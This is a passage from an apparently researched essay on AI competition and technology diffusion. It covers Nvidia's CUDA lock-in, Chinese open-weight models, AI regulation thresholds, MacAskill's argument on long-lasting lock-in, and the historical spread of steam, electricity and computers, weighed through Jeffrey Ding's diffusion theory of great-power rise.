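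Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which translates their instructions for the chip and can support chips from several makers. Nvidia's competitor AMD also offers a tool that converts much CUDA code to run on AMD's chips. Like the rotary converter in the 1890s, these tools make it easier to mix two systems, but a program may still run more slowly on the new chip.

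The biggest buyers have already reduced their dependence on Nvidia. Google trains Gemini on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Such companies can pay engineers to rewrite software and spread the expense over large orders, which a university laboratory can't. Even so, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, according to Taboga. That growth wasn't all due to CUDA, because Nvidia's chips are also very fast and demand for computing was growing everywhere. The advantage CUDA gives Nvidia may also shrink as AI gets better at programming, since coding models should be good at translating a routine and checking that the new version gives the same answer faster.

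Chinese companies have a stronger reason to leave Nvidia, since Washington can cut off their supply. Huawei makes AI chips called Ascend and a software platform called CANN, an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Huawei's chips to run the model. Switching chips is easier for running a finished model than for training one, because running it doesn't require thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. The following month DeepSeek released an experimental model that Huawei's chips could run on the day it came out.

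In Arthur's model, a small subsidy can't rescue a technology that is far behind. Losing access to the leading technology has a much larger effect, because every Chinese company then has to consider switching at about the same time. If Huawei succeeds, China will no longer depend on an American company. But a developer in a third country who adopts Huawei's chips and software may only be replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones.

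### Ideas that suit the hardware

Hardware can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this effect in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, and ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another. Neural networks spent decades out of favour partly because nobody had built the right chip. GPUs, which were developed for games, could do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and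 a year later other researchers trained a similar network on a few machines with GPUs.

The transformer fits the same account. Earlier language models had to finish processing one word before starting the next, which left much of a GPU idle. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes all the words in a passage at once during training, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Chipmakers then adapted their chips to it. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has a component called the Transformer Engine, and a startup called Etched has designed a chip that runs only transformers. A new model design now has to compete on chips and software that engineers have tuned for the transformer.

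Even so, the transformer has merit because it makes good use of cheap parallel computing. It is hard to say how well other designs would have done with the same money and attention. The same is true of the nuclear reactor designs that engineers never developed.

Some evidence suggests that AI research has narrowed. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stagnated in recent years. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and had more influence. But the study came out two years before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how the rush into language models affected that diversity. Research may also have narrowed because researchers found methods that work.

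New designs have replaced popular ones before. The transformer itself displaced earlier language models within a few years, despite researchers' experience with them. In 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which keeps a running summary of a text. When the text gets twice as long, Mamba needs twice as much computation, while the transformer's comparisons between words need four times as much. Nvidia and the Chinese technology company Alibaba have since released models that combine transformers with designs of this kind. However, Gu and Dao designed Mamba to suit a GPU's memory, and they built its second version around the multiplications that GPUs do fastest. So a new design can still catch on, but it helps if the design runs well on existing chips.

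A shortage of chips also changes how models are designed. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes how Chinese developers have reduced the computing their models need. Most of their models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each input, and DeepSeek introduced a way of compressing what a model holds in memory. Both techniques modify the transformer rather than replace it.

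Google invented the transformer but gained no lasting hold over the industry. It published the design, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Nearly every rival now depends on the same design, and customers can still switch between providers.

### Building on Chinese open-weight models

Many developers depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run instead of renting access. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while American companies mostly keep their best models closed. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that developers have published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 83,000 of Google's on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. These counts measure experimentation better than daily use, since an adapted version stays on the site even if nobody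 runs it.

Price is an important reason for choosing open-weight models. Osaji puts the price of Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at about $1.71 per million tokens, compared with about $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers can also adapt an open-weight model to a local language and run it on their own machines without paying for each use. Closed models are often more capable, but a health service that needs simple advice in a language few models handle well may gain more from adapting a slightly weaker open-weight model.

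Munga argues that African developers who use Chinese models are not choosing China and would use American models if those met their needs. For example, the developer of Sunflower, a language model for Uganda, built it on the Chinese model Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing to run and could fit on a phone. It could also learn from speech, which matters where many people can't read.

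One developer is a small sample, but this project switched from a Chinese supplier to an American one for practical reasons, even though it might have been expected to get locked in to the first. Much of the work in adapting a model to a language is collecting text and recordings, which a developer can reuse with a different model. An open-weight model is also safer to depend on than a subscription in one respect, because its maker can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

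A model's maker does control future releases. A developer who wants a better model in two years needs someone to release one, and Alibaba could keep its best work closed. Switching from Qwen to DeepSeek or Kimi would end the developer's dependence on Alibaba but not on China. Osaji cites an industry estimate that up to 80 percent of developers using open-weight tools build on Chinese models. This dependence on China would be much harder to escape if future Chinese models also ran best on Chinese chips.

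European governments have a similar worry about American companies. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that as AI takes over writing and maintaining software, control over the means of producing it becomes more important to Germany and Europe. A program that Claude wrote will still run if the subscription ends, but the organisation using it would become dependent later if nobody there understood the program well enough to change it.

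### Standards, data centres and laws

Governments can most easily steer a technology while it is young, when they know least about the harm it will do. The British academic David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Early rules for AI therefore matter a great deal, but the people who write them have to guess which harms to prevent.

The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The EU chose this test when the amount of computing was a fairly good guide to what a model could do, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. The Act allows the European Commission to revise the figure, which is sensible because the original reasons for it may no longer apply. But the approach has already spread. California's 2025 law on frontier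 models also uses a computing threshold, set ten times higher, and companies have begun to organise their compliance around such numbers.

Rules can also entrench large companies, even unintentionally. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* notes that this can strengthen concentration.

A standard can instead make it easier to switch AI providers. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol in 2024, its rivals adopted it, and a year later Anthropic handed it to a foundation. Dropping the protocol would now be inconvenient for software makers, but it makes it easier for their customers to move from Anthropic to another provider.

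Data centres are physically hard to move. The chips inside may need replacing after a few years, but a power line or substation lasts for decades and makes the next data centre nearby cheaper to build. Under a programme that Osaji dates to 2022, China has steered computing work to its western provinces, where energy is easier to get. A country that builds in the wrong place loses money, but its companies can still rent computing power elsewhere if governments let them.

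### Choices that could outlast their makers

These forms of lock-in might last for years or decades, but the philosopher William MacAskill thinks the effects of some choices about advanced AI could last far longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he responds to the view that, unless humanity goes extinct, the effects of what people do now will eventually fade. He looks for effects that could easily have been avoided, would last for much of civilisation's future, and would make that future predictably better or worse.

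MacAskill's clearest example is an institution run by AGI. A dominant country that wanted to keep its constitution forever could train an AGI to enforce that constitution, build police and military robots that obey it, and store copies of the AGI in many places. It could periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and the next generation disagrees with them, and neither would need to happen to an AGI. Rival countries could enforce a permanent treaty similarly if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

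A government wouldn't need to achieve all this at once. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then for forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He isn't certain any of it will happen, but thinks it likely enough to matter.

The most natural objection is that everything so far has changed or disappeared, including empires and religions whose founders meant them to be eternal. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. But we know the ball will settle because we understand friction and have watched it happen many times, whereas nobody has watched a civilisation settle. The comparison shows only that constant change could end, not that it is likely to.

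People may also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises a different set of AI scenarios, in which humanity slowly loses control, for assuming that society would not seriously oppose the slide towards disaster. He argues that conflict and collective action can slow or reverse it. This objection applies well to the early stages of MacAskill's account, when a government still depends on human soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. It is weaker for the later stages, when loyal machines would have replaced those people.

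A third difficulty is technical, since the scheme needs an AGI that reliably keeps one goal for centuries, and nobody yet knows how to build one. The AGI would also have to apply its constitution to situations its makers never imagined. The government might fail in a crisis if the AGI read the text rigidly, but a flexible reading could gradually turn it into a different constitution. MacAskill accepts that values can persist in a modified form, as he thinks those of the American founders have for 250 years, but the original choice settles less the more modification he allows.

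Finally, a choice can have lasting effects even if no one can predict whether they will be good. Remington's mechanics had no idea that they were influencing how people would type for more than a century. MacAskill's argument is strongest for extreme cases such as a global dictatorship, which most people would expect to make the future worse. It is much harder to predict whether the world will be better off in a thousand years if one company's models, or one country's technical standards, win today.

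## How steam, electricity and computers spread through economies

An early lead is most valuable if the technology produces large gains while the lead lasts. Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to make workers much more productive, and supporters of the long-process view expect something similar from AI. If they are right, the leader's rivals will have a long time to catch up before AI produces large gains.

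### Inventors who depend on each other

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard explanation for this slowness. An electric motor is of little use until someone builds a lathe, a pump or a lift around it. Better motors make it more worthwhile to design such machines, and a wider choice of machines brings motor makers more customers and more reason to improve the motor. Each group benefits from the other's progress but also has to wait for it, which slows the spread of the technology.

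Progress can stall because neither the firms that make motors nor those that build lathes receive all the benefit of their own work. Suppose a better motor would cost £10 million to develop, and would bring £8 million to its maker and £7 million to the lathe makers. Together they would gain £5 million, but the motor maker would lose £2 million, so it does not develop the motor. The lathe makers may be holding back a new design for the same reason. They could agree to share the gains, but such an agreement is hard to arrange among hundreds of firms when nobody knows which uses will matter.

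A large early customer can break the deadlock, as the American armed forces and space programme did for microchips in the early 1960s, when the chips cost too much for most businesses. A supplier can also break it by doing some of its customers' work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the Detroit Edison Company offered in 1905 to lend motors to factories and install them free, because switching to electricity did not automatically make factories more productive.

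### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later, steam supplied no more power in Britain than water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to the growth of output per worker. It uses growth accounting to divide that growth between additional equipment and greater efficiency, then calculates how much of each came from steam engines and railways.

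| Period | Percentage points that steam added to Britain's annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

At the rates for each period, steam would have raised output per worker by a total of 0.6 percent over the thirty years from 1800 to 1830 and by almost 8 percent over the twenty years from 1850 to 1870.

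Early steam engines burned too much coal to compete with water power in many places. Engines before Watt's needed about 30 pounds of coal to do work that his did with 12.5 pounds and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5. Cornish tin mines adopted high-pressure engines early because coal was expensive there, but the engines did not pay in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the 1840s. Steam power cost a Lancashire mill about £20 per horsepower per year in both 1800 and 1830, and only £8 by 1870.

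The largest gains also came from railways, which didn't exist as a use for steam when Watt sold his first engines. The first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. When steam's contribution peaked, railways accounted for more than two-thirds of it. Crafts's figures leave out indirect benefits, such as those from factories clustering in cities. He thinks these came mostly after 1850, so including them would probably make steam's early contribution even smaller relative to its later one.

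### Electricity

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the usual comparison for computers in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electricity generator). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats some of his figures. Around 1900, about two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory machinery's power.

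In the factories Devine describes, a single steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. Other belts went through holes in the ceiling to the next floor, and fires could spread through them. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

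The first factories to use electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. One motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some factories changed to "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors and about a mile of shafting. Finally, "unit drive" put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

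Lower energy bills were a minor benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but energy for the machines was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product. Even a factory at the top of both ranges would have saved less than 1 percent of its production costs.

Getting rid of the shafts helped much more. Managers could put the machines in the order of the work, so a part moved from each machine to the next instead of back and forth across the building. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who had adopted electricity early, so the average factory may have gained less.

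Most factories did not have unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, until after the First World War. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which one motor runs several machines, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign machines built for belts, and cheap electricity from power companies became widely available only in the 1910s. Owners had little reason to scrap a factory that still worked, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962. Electric motors supplied 25 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

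The gain was large when it came. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, calculate that output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

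Electric motors clearly helped raise manufacturing productivity in both the United States and Britain, but they were probably not the only cause of the American surge. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration to the United States from Europe, and real industrial wages there were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but British manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937.

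### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David remarks in *Computer and Dynamo* that people could have said much the same about dynamos in 1900.

Solow may have looked too early for the effect of computers on productivity. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites estimates that computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8 percent in 1990. By this measure, the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as factories had been electrified at the start of the twentieth century. David also shows that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has spread more than halfway.

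Offices at first used computers much as factories had used their first motors. Many companies used personal computers as little more than screens and keyboards for their old mainframes. Secretaries could produce better-looking letters, but they also had to deal with style sheets, software faults and backup copies. Bresnahan (1996) studied large organisations that were replacing mainframes with networks of smaller computers. The change was slow because each organisation had to reinvent how it worked, and off-the-shelf software was little help with complex or unusual tasks.

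American productivity growth finally sped up in the late 1990s. Output per hour in business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and 2.4 percent a year from 1996 to 2001. According to figures that Crafts takes from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, computing and telecommunications account for the entire increase. Their contribution rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, while the contribution of everything else stayed at about 0.65.

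But the comparison with electric factories is a loose one. About 60 percent of computers' additional contribution to growth came from businesses buying more computing equipment, and the rest came from making that equipment more efficiently. Efficiency in the rest of the economy, where the benefits of better-organised offices should mostly appear, grew more slowly than in the early 1990s. These figures are good evidence that computers eventually raised productivity, but not that reorganisation was the reason. The faster growth faded after about 2004.

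Crafts thinks computing raised productivity quickly by historical standards. Even from 1974 to 1990, when Solow saw little effect, it added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, more than steam ever added in Britain. Crafts suggests the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. A new technology usually pays off only after complementary investment in skills, reorganisation and equipment. Official statistics count a new machine as an investment but mostly leave out a trained team or a better way of working. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this omission makes productivity look too low while firms are investing and its growth look too high afterwards. On a graph, measured productivity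 dips and then climbs, roughly in a J shape.

A hypothetical insurer has 100 employees, who each settle 1,000 claims a year. It buys an AI system and has 20 employees spend two years redesigning the work around the system. In the third year, those 20 return to settling claims, and each of the 100 employees can now settle 1,200 a year.

| Year | Employees settling claims | Claims settled | Measured productivity (claims per employee) | Corrected productivity |
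|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 80 | 80,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 80,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 120,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 |

Measured productivity falls by 20 percent in the first year because the statistics include the wages of the 20 employees but not the value of the redesign. The 50 percent rise in the third year overstates the gain, because the insurer gave up 40,000 claims' worth of work to achieve it. If wear and a normal return on that investment come to 25 percent a year, 10,000 of the additional claims only offset them. The other 10,000 are a real productivity gain of 10 percent.

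Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated the missing investment for computers in the United States. They used stock-market values because a company's value tends to rise by more than the price of the computers it buys. With this investment included, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. This estimate may be too high, since share prices can also rise because a company faces less competition or because investors are too hopeful.

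The slump can also be real. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) models an economy in which output grows slowly or even falls while people develop the skills and equipment that a new technology needs, and growth takes off only once there is enough of both.

Either account makes it hard to judge a technology early. The insurer's figures for the first two years would have been the same if the redesign had never produced any benefit. A productivity dip is therefore no evidence that a boom is coming, and someone who always blames bad figures on the J-curve could defend a useless technology for years.

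### Whether the delays have shortened

Countries now adopt new technologies sooner after their invention than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average delay was more than a century for steamships and motor ships, around 15 years for personal computers and less than ten for the internet. Some of this fall may come from the data, since nobody can yet observe a 60-year delay for a technology that is 30 years old. But the internet reached nearly every country so quickly that the fall must be largely real.

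A country can have a technology without using it widely. Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been closing the gap with rich countries in how soon new technologies arrived, while falling further behind in how intensively they used them. An office with one computer counts as having adopted computing, but it may work much as it did before.

The delay before a technology raises productivity is harder to compare. Crafts puts it at about 80 years for steam, counting from Watt's engine, and about 40 years for electricity, counting from the first commercial power stations. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version of his study, dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. For computers, the delay was about 25 years from the first microprocessor in 1971, but about 45 years from the first commercial computers in the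 early 1950s. Whether computing was much faster than electricity or no faster therefore depends on the starting date. AI has the same problem, since we could count from the first research programmes of the 1950s or from ChatGPT in 2022.

Latecomers may adopt a technology faster than pioneers. Britain was well behind the United States in supplying cheap electricity to factories, but it built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. According to David and Wright, Britain moved this fast because it could adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. This supports the long-process view, at least for technologies that a rival can buy or copy.

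### How far the comparison holds for AI

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and people chose them because they succeeded. That leaves out technologies that started slowly and never changed much. In the 1950s, for example, enthusiasts promised that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter. Someone who expected it to follow electricity's timetable would have predicted a boom in the 1990s that never came. The history of electricity shows that a technology can succeed after a slow start, but most technologies that start slowly probably don't speed up later.

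It is also unclear which technologies count as general-purpose. David and Wright note that one set of criteria admits the waterwheel, lasers, the internet and even the factory system, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions. If we can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, calling AI one doesn't tell us much about its future.

David, who did most to popularise the comparison between computers and electricity, warned against using it to make forecasts. He thought the history of electricity gave people in 1990 good reason not to give up on computers. But they could not use it to predict whether or when productivity would surge, because that depended on what companies and governments did next.

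The most important difference is that AI can help reorganize the business that adopts it, which an electric motor could not do. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and teach employees to use them. If it could do the insurer's redesign in a month, there would be almost no dip. But some of the delay has little to do with the amount of work. Managers still have to agree to close a department, regulators may have to approve the new process, and customers have to trust it.

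AI can also help to improve itself, which older technologies did only to a small extent. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that produced their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but people still did almost all the inventing. If AI takes over much of that work, the century between Watt's engine and steam's peak will be a poor guide to how fast AI models improve, though it might still be a reasonable one to how slowly organisations change.

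Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova argue in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* that AI is better understood as a large technical system than as a general-purpose technology. They take the idea from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power networks. Such a system has many parts, such as AI's algorithms, data and chips, that are useful only in combination. The parts develop unevenly, and the one furthest behind limits the rest, as a shortage of power stations would limit a city full of electric motors.

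This idea is compatible with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, since electricity is the main example for both, but it changes how we judge a lead. A country with the best algorithms may gain little from improving them further if it is short of chips or electricity, and a rival with weaker algorithms could overtake it by fixing its own bottlenecks.

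## Which countries gained most from past industrial revolutions

When a technology takes decades to produce large benefits, the country that invents it may not be the one that gains most. Political scientists have two explanations for which countries gained most in the past. In the older one, leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating innovation in a fast-growing new industry, such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. It makes large profits by selling what few others can make, until rivals learn to copy its products. FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who attributed the dominance of past great powers to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

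Jeffrey Ding argues instead that spreading a general-purpose technology widely matters more than inventing it. He first proposed this theory in his Oxford doctoral thesis (Ding 2021), which grew into *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

A small productivity gain across much of the economy can raise output more than a large gain in one new industry. If a new industry that makes up 3 percent of a country's output doubles its productivity with the same number of workers, the country produces 3 percent more. A machine that makes workers 10 percent more productive across 60 percent of the economy adds 6 percent. The new industry may still matter more for a while if its gains come sooner or if foreigners pay high prices for its products.

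| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while few rivals can make the product | Decades after the first breakthrough |
| Where they come | In one or a few new industries | Across many industries, including old ones |
| What the winner does best | Invents first and keeps rivals out | Adapts inventions, including foreign ones, to many uses |
| Institutions that matter | Top research centres, elite experts and their ties to firms in the key industry | Wide training of ordinary engineers, links between universities and firms, and common standards |

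### Britain and iron machinery

British cotton mills grew explosively from the 1780s, so cotton is the natural choice for leading-sector theory, but Ding gives more weight to iron. Henry Cort's puddling process, developed in the 1780s, made wrought iron cheap and plentiful. As Ding points out in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), iron goods were a small part of British exports and earned no great monopoly profits. Iron's larger effect came only from about 1815, after cheap iron had encouraged precision machine-making and other industries had begun to use iron machines.

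France was also producing major breakthroughs at the time, so Ding attributes Britain's advantage to its ordinary mechanics, who knew more about machinery than those elsewhere. In Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews with Ding's reply, he gives the example of mechanics' institutes, which taught mechanics in night lectures. But London's institute opened only in 1823, too late to explain how mechanisation began, though such classes may help explain why it kept spreading.

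In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, Ding said he was asking how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. He doesn't offer this as a complete explanation of that rise.

### The United States and Germany

Germany had the strongest claim to scientific leadership in the late nineteenth century. It dominated the new chemical industry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Yet the United States replaced Britain as the leading economy before the First World War.

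Ding attributes this to interchangeable manufacturing. American factories used machine tools, which cut and shape metal, to make parts so alike that any of them would fit any product of the same model. Workers no longer had to file each part to fit. The method spread across industries, including sewing machines and bicycles. Britain, France and Germany also built very sophisticated machine tools, so the United States had no clear lead in inventing them, but it used them in more industries.

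Education was part of the reason. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded colleges in every state to teach practical subjects, including the "mechanic arts", and many of them set up engineering programmes. According to Ding, Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but it taught them mostly theory and gave them weaker ties to industry.

Americans also agreed on standards sooner than Germans did. In 1864 the toolmaker William Sellers proposed a standard screw thread at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a private centre that brought engineers and manufacturers together. With a common thread, a bolt from one workshop fits a nut from another, and a factory can buy machines from several makers without stocking separate screws for each.

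One problem with this case is that the United States already had much of its industrial advantage before the period Ding studies, 1870 to 1914. According to Works in Progress' *The Decline and Fall of Britain*, output per worker was 50 percent higher in American industry than in British industry by 1870, and 100 percent higher by 1914.

The other problem is that manufacturing may not explain how the United States overtook Britain. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes the American and German overtaking more to workers leaving farms and to developments in services than to changes in relative manufacturing productivity. Ding could answer that machine tools also made the reapers that let fewer people bring in a harvest and the typewriters that changed office work. This may well be right, but it would need evidence from farms and offices.

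### The United States and Japan

Japan is Ding's best case against leading-sector theory, which predicted an outcome that didn't happen. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and took much of the world car market. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding recalls a late-1980s poll in which more Americans saw Japan as a national security threat than saw the Soviet Union as one. He says Japan reached about 90 percent of American productivity and then stalled in the 1990s, though in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) he puts the smallest productivity gap at 5 percent.

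Ding's explanation is that Japan made excellent electronics but was slower to use computers across its economy, especially in services. It trained too few software engineers. Its education ministry tried to control the software curriculum and concentrated on a few centres of excellence, while American universities set their own courses and many more of them taught computer science. The United States also attracted programmers from abroad.

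He accepts that fiscal and monetary policy mattered too. Japanese share and property prices crashed in the early 1990s, several years before computers greatly raised American productivity. The crash probably explains the start of Japan's stall better than a shortage of programmers, though the shortage may help explain why Japan didn't share in the later boom.

David Kang, one of the reviewers in the 2025 roundtable, thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States. Ding replies that at its peak in the early 1990s Japan had about 85 percent of American output per head and 71 percent of total American output. These two figures can't use the same prices, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 percent of American output per head would make its economy only a little over 40 percent as large. The 71 percent most likely reflects an unusually strong yen. Kang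 therefore seems right about total size, but the question of why Japan stopped catching up in efficiency remains open.

### A test on more countries

Three cases are very few for a general theory, but Ding's book also includes a statistical test with a much wider range of countries. He finds that countries that trained software engineers more broadly also used computers more widely. Two reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, consider this a useful check on whether the theory applies beyond the great powers.

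The test covers only the link between skills and the use of computers. Ding's claim that wide use of a technology decides which country leads still depends on the three histories. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in such data, because a country with many computers has more reason to train programmers, and a rich country can more easily afford both computers and training.

### What Ding concludes about China

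Ding thinks people overrate China because they count research papers, patents and famous laboratories, which measure innovation. He told the US Senate's intelligence committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that China is "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by how well it spreads technology. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he bases this judgment on China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

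Ding cites the Soviet Union as a historical warning. It spent heavily on research, had many scientists with doctorates, and launched the first satellite. But its planned economy was bad at moving new technology from laboratories into ordinary factories, and it never computerised on a large scale. Ding holds to his view despite China's strength in electric vehicles, since Japan also had a few brilliant industries while others lagged.

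However, one of Ding's own figures counts against this argument. Kang notes that the book attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to greater efficiency rather than to more workers, equipment or education. A poor country usually becomes more efficient largely by adopting methods already used elsewhere, so China must have been good at spreading at least some technologies. Ding could reasonably reply that copying the assembly lines of richer countries is easier than being among the first to reorganise work around AI.

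Sources disagree about how widely China now uses AI. Stimson's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in places such as factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The Wire China (2026) reports that China's adoption rates are still significantly below American ones. Both could be true if China has adopted AI more widely in heavy industry than in offices.

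Ding's forecast has changed little. In 2022 he told Stanford HAI that AI might not affect national productivity growth until the 2050s, four decades after the advances of the 2010s. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon". In late 2025 he still thought the United States was well placed to win it.

Ding has become much more critical of American policy. In an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he argues that the Trump administration has done far more to damage America's ability to spread AI than to help it. He has also criticised shutting out Chinese students, who add to the supply of AI engineers. He still thinks the United States has the better institutions, but is less confident that it will keep them.

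### Hindsight and causation

Drezner now agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies are general-purpose. Twenty-five years ago, many people would have named nanotechnology. Ding answers that there are early signs. For example, patents citing machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology patents. This is decent evidence that inventors in many fields find AI useful, but it doesn't show how soon ordinary firms will.

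Hindsight also affects the historical cases. Ding usually lists steam, electricity and the computer as the general-purpose technologies, yet he explains Britain's rise mainly by iron machinery and America's mainly by machine tools. He has a good reason, since steam and electricity raised productivity too late to explain who was ahead by 1830 or 1914. But a researcher who knows which country won and can choose among several technologies will probably find one that spread well in that country.

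Wei and Solingen find a similar problem with Ding's account of institutions, which says that wide engineering training matters but doesn't specify in advance which kinds will work. Ding concedes this but replies that the training still serves the same purpose, even though its form has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees. His theory would be easier to test if someone used it to rank today's countries by their training systems and checked the ranking in twenty years.

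Innovation and diffusion also tend to go together. A country that invents a technology has the first experts, suppliers and customers, who help the technology spread. Britain was unusually good at both, so its success fits either theory. Japan is a better test because it led in several industries without spreading computers widely, and it didn't overtake the United States.

The most important limit of Ding's cases is that they can't show what would have happened if one country had been far ahead and able to keep its inventions to itself, which is the situation the race view predicts for AI. Ding says in Kuo's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025) that in all his cases several advanced economies were competing to produce the fundamental breakthroughs. Since the inventions were available to all of them, it makes sense that the country that used them best won.

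Ding doubts AI will produce such a situation. Asked in 2024 about AI systems that help build better AI systems, he said people would still have to monitor and deploy them and reorganise work around them. He also accepted that using AI might require skills other than engineering, such as clear communication. If AI systems took over much of the engineering, a country's supply of engineers would be a weaker guide to how fast it could adopt AI.

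### The part played by war

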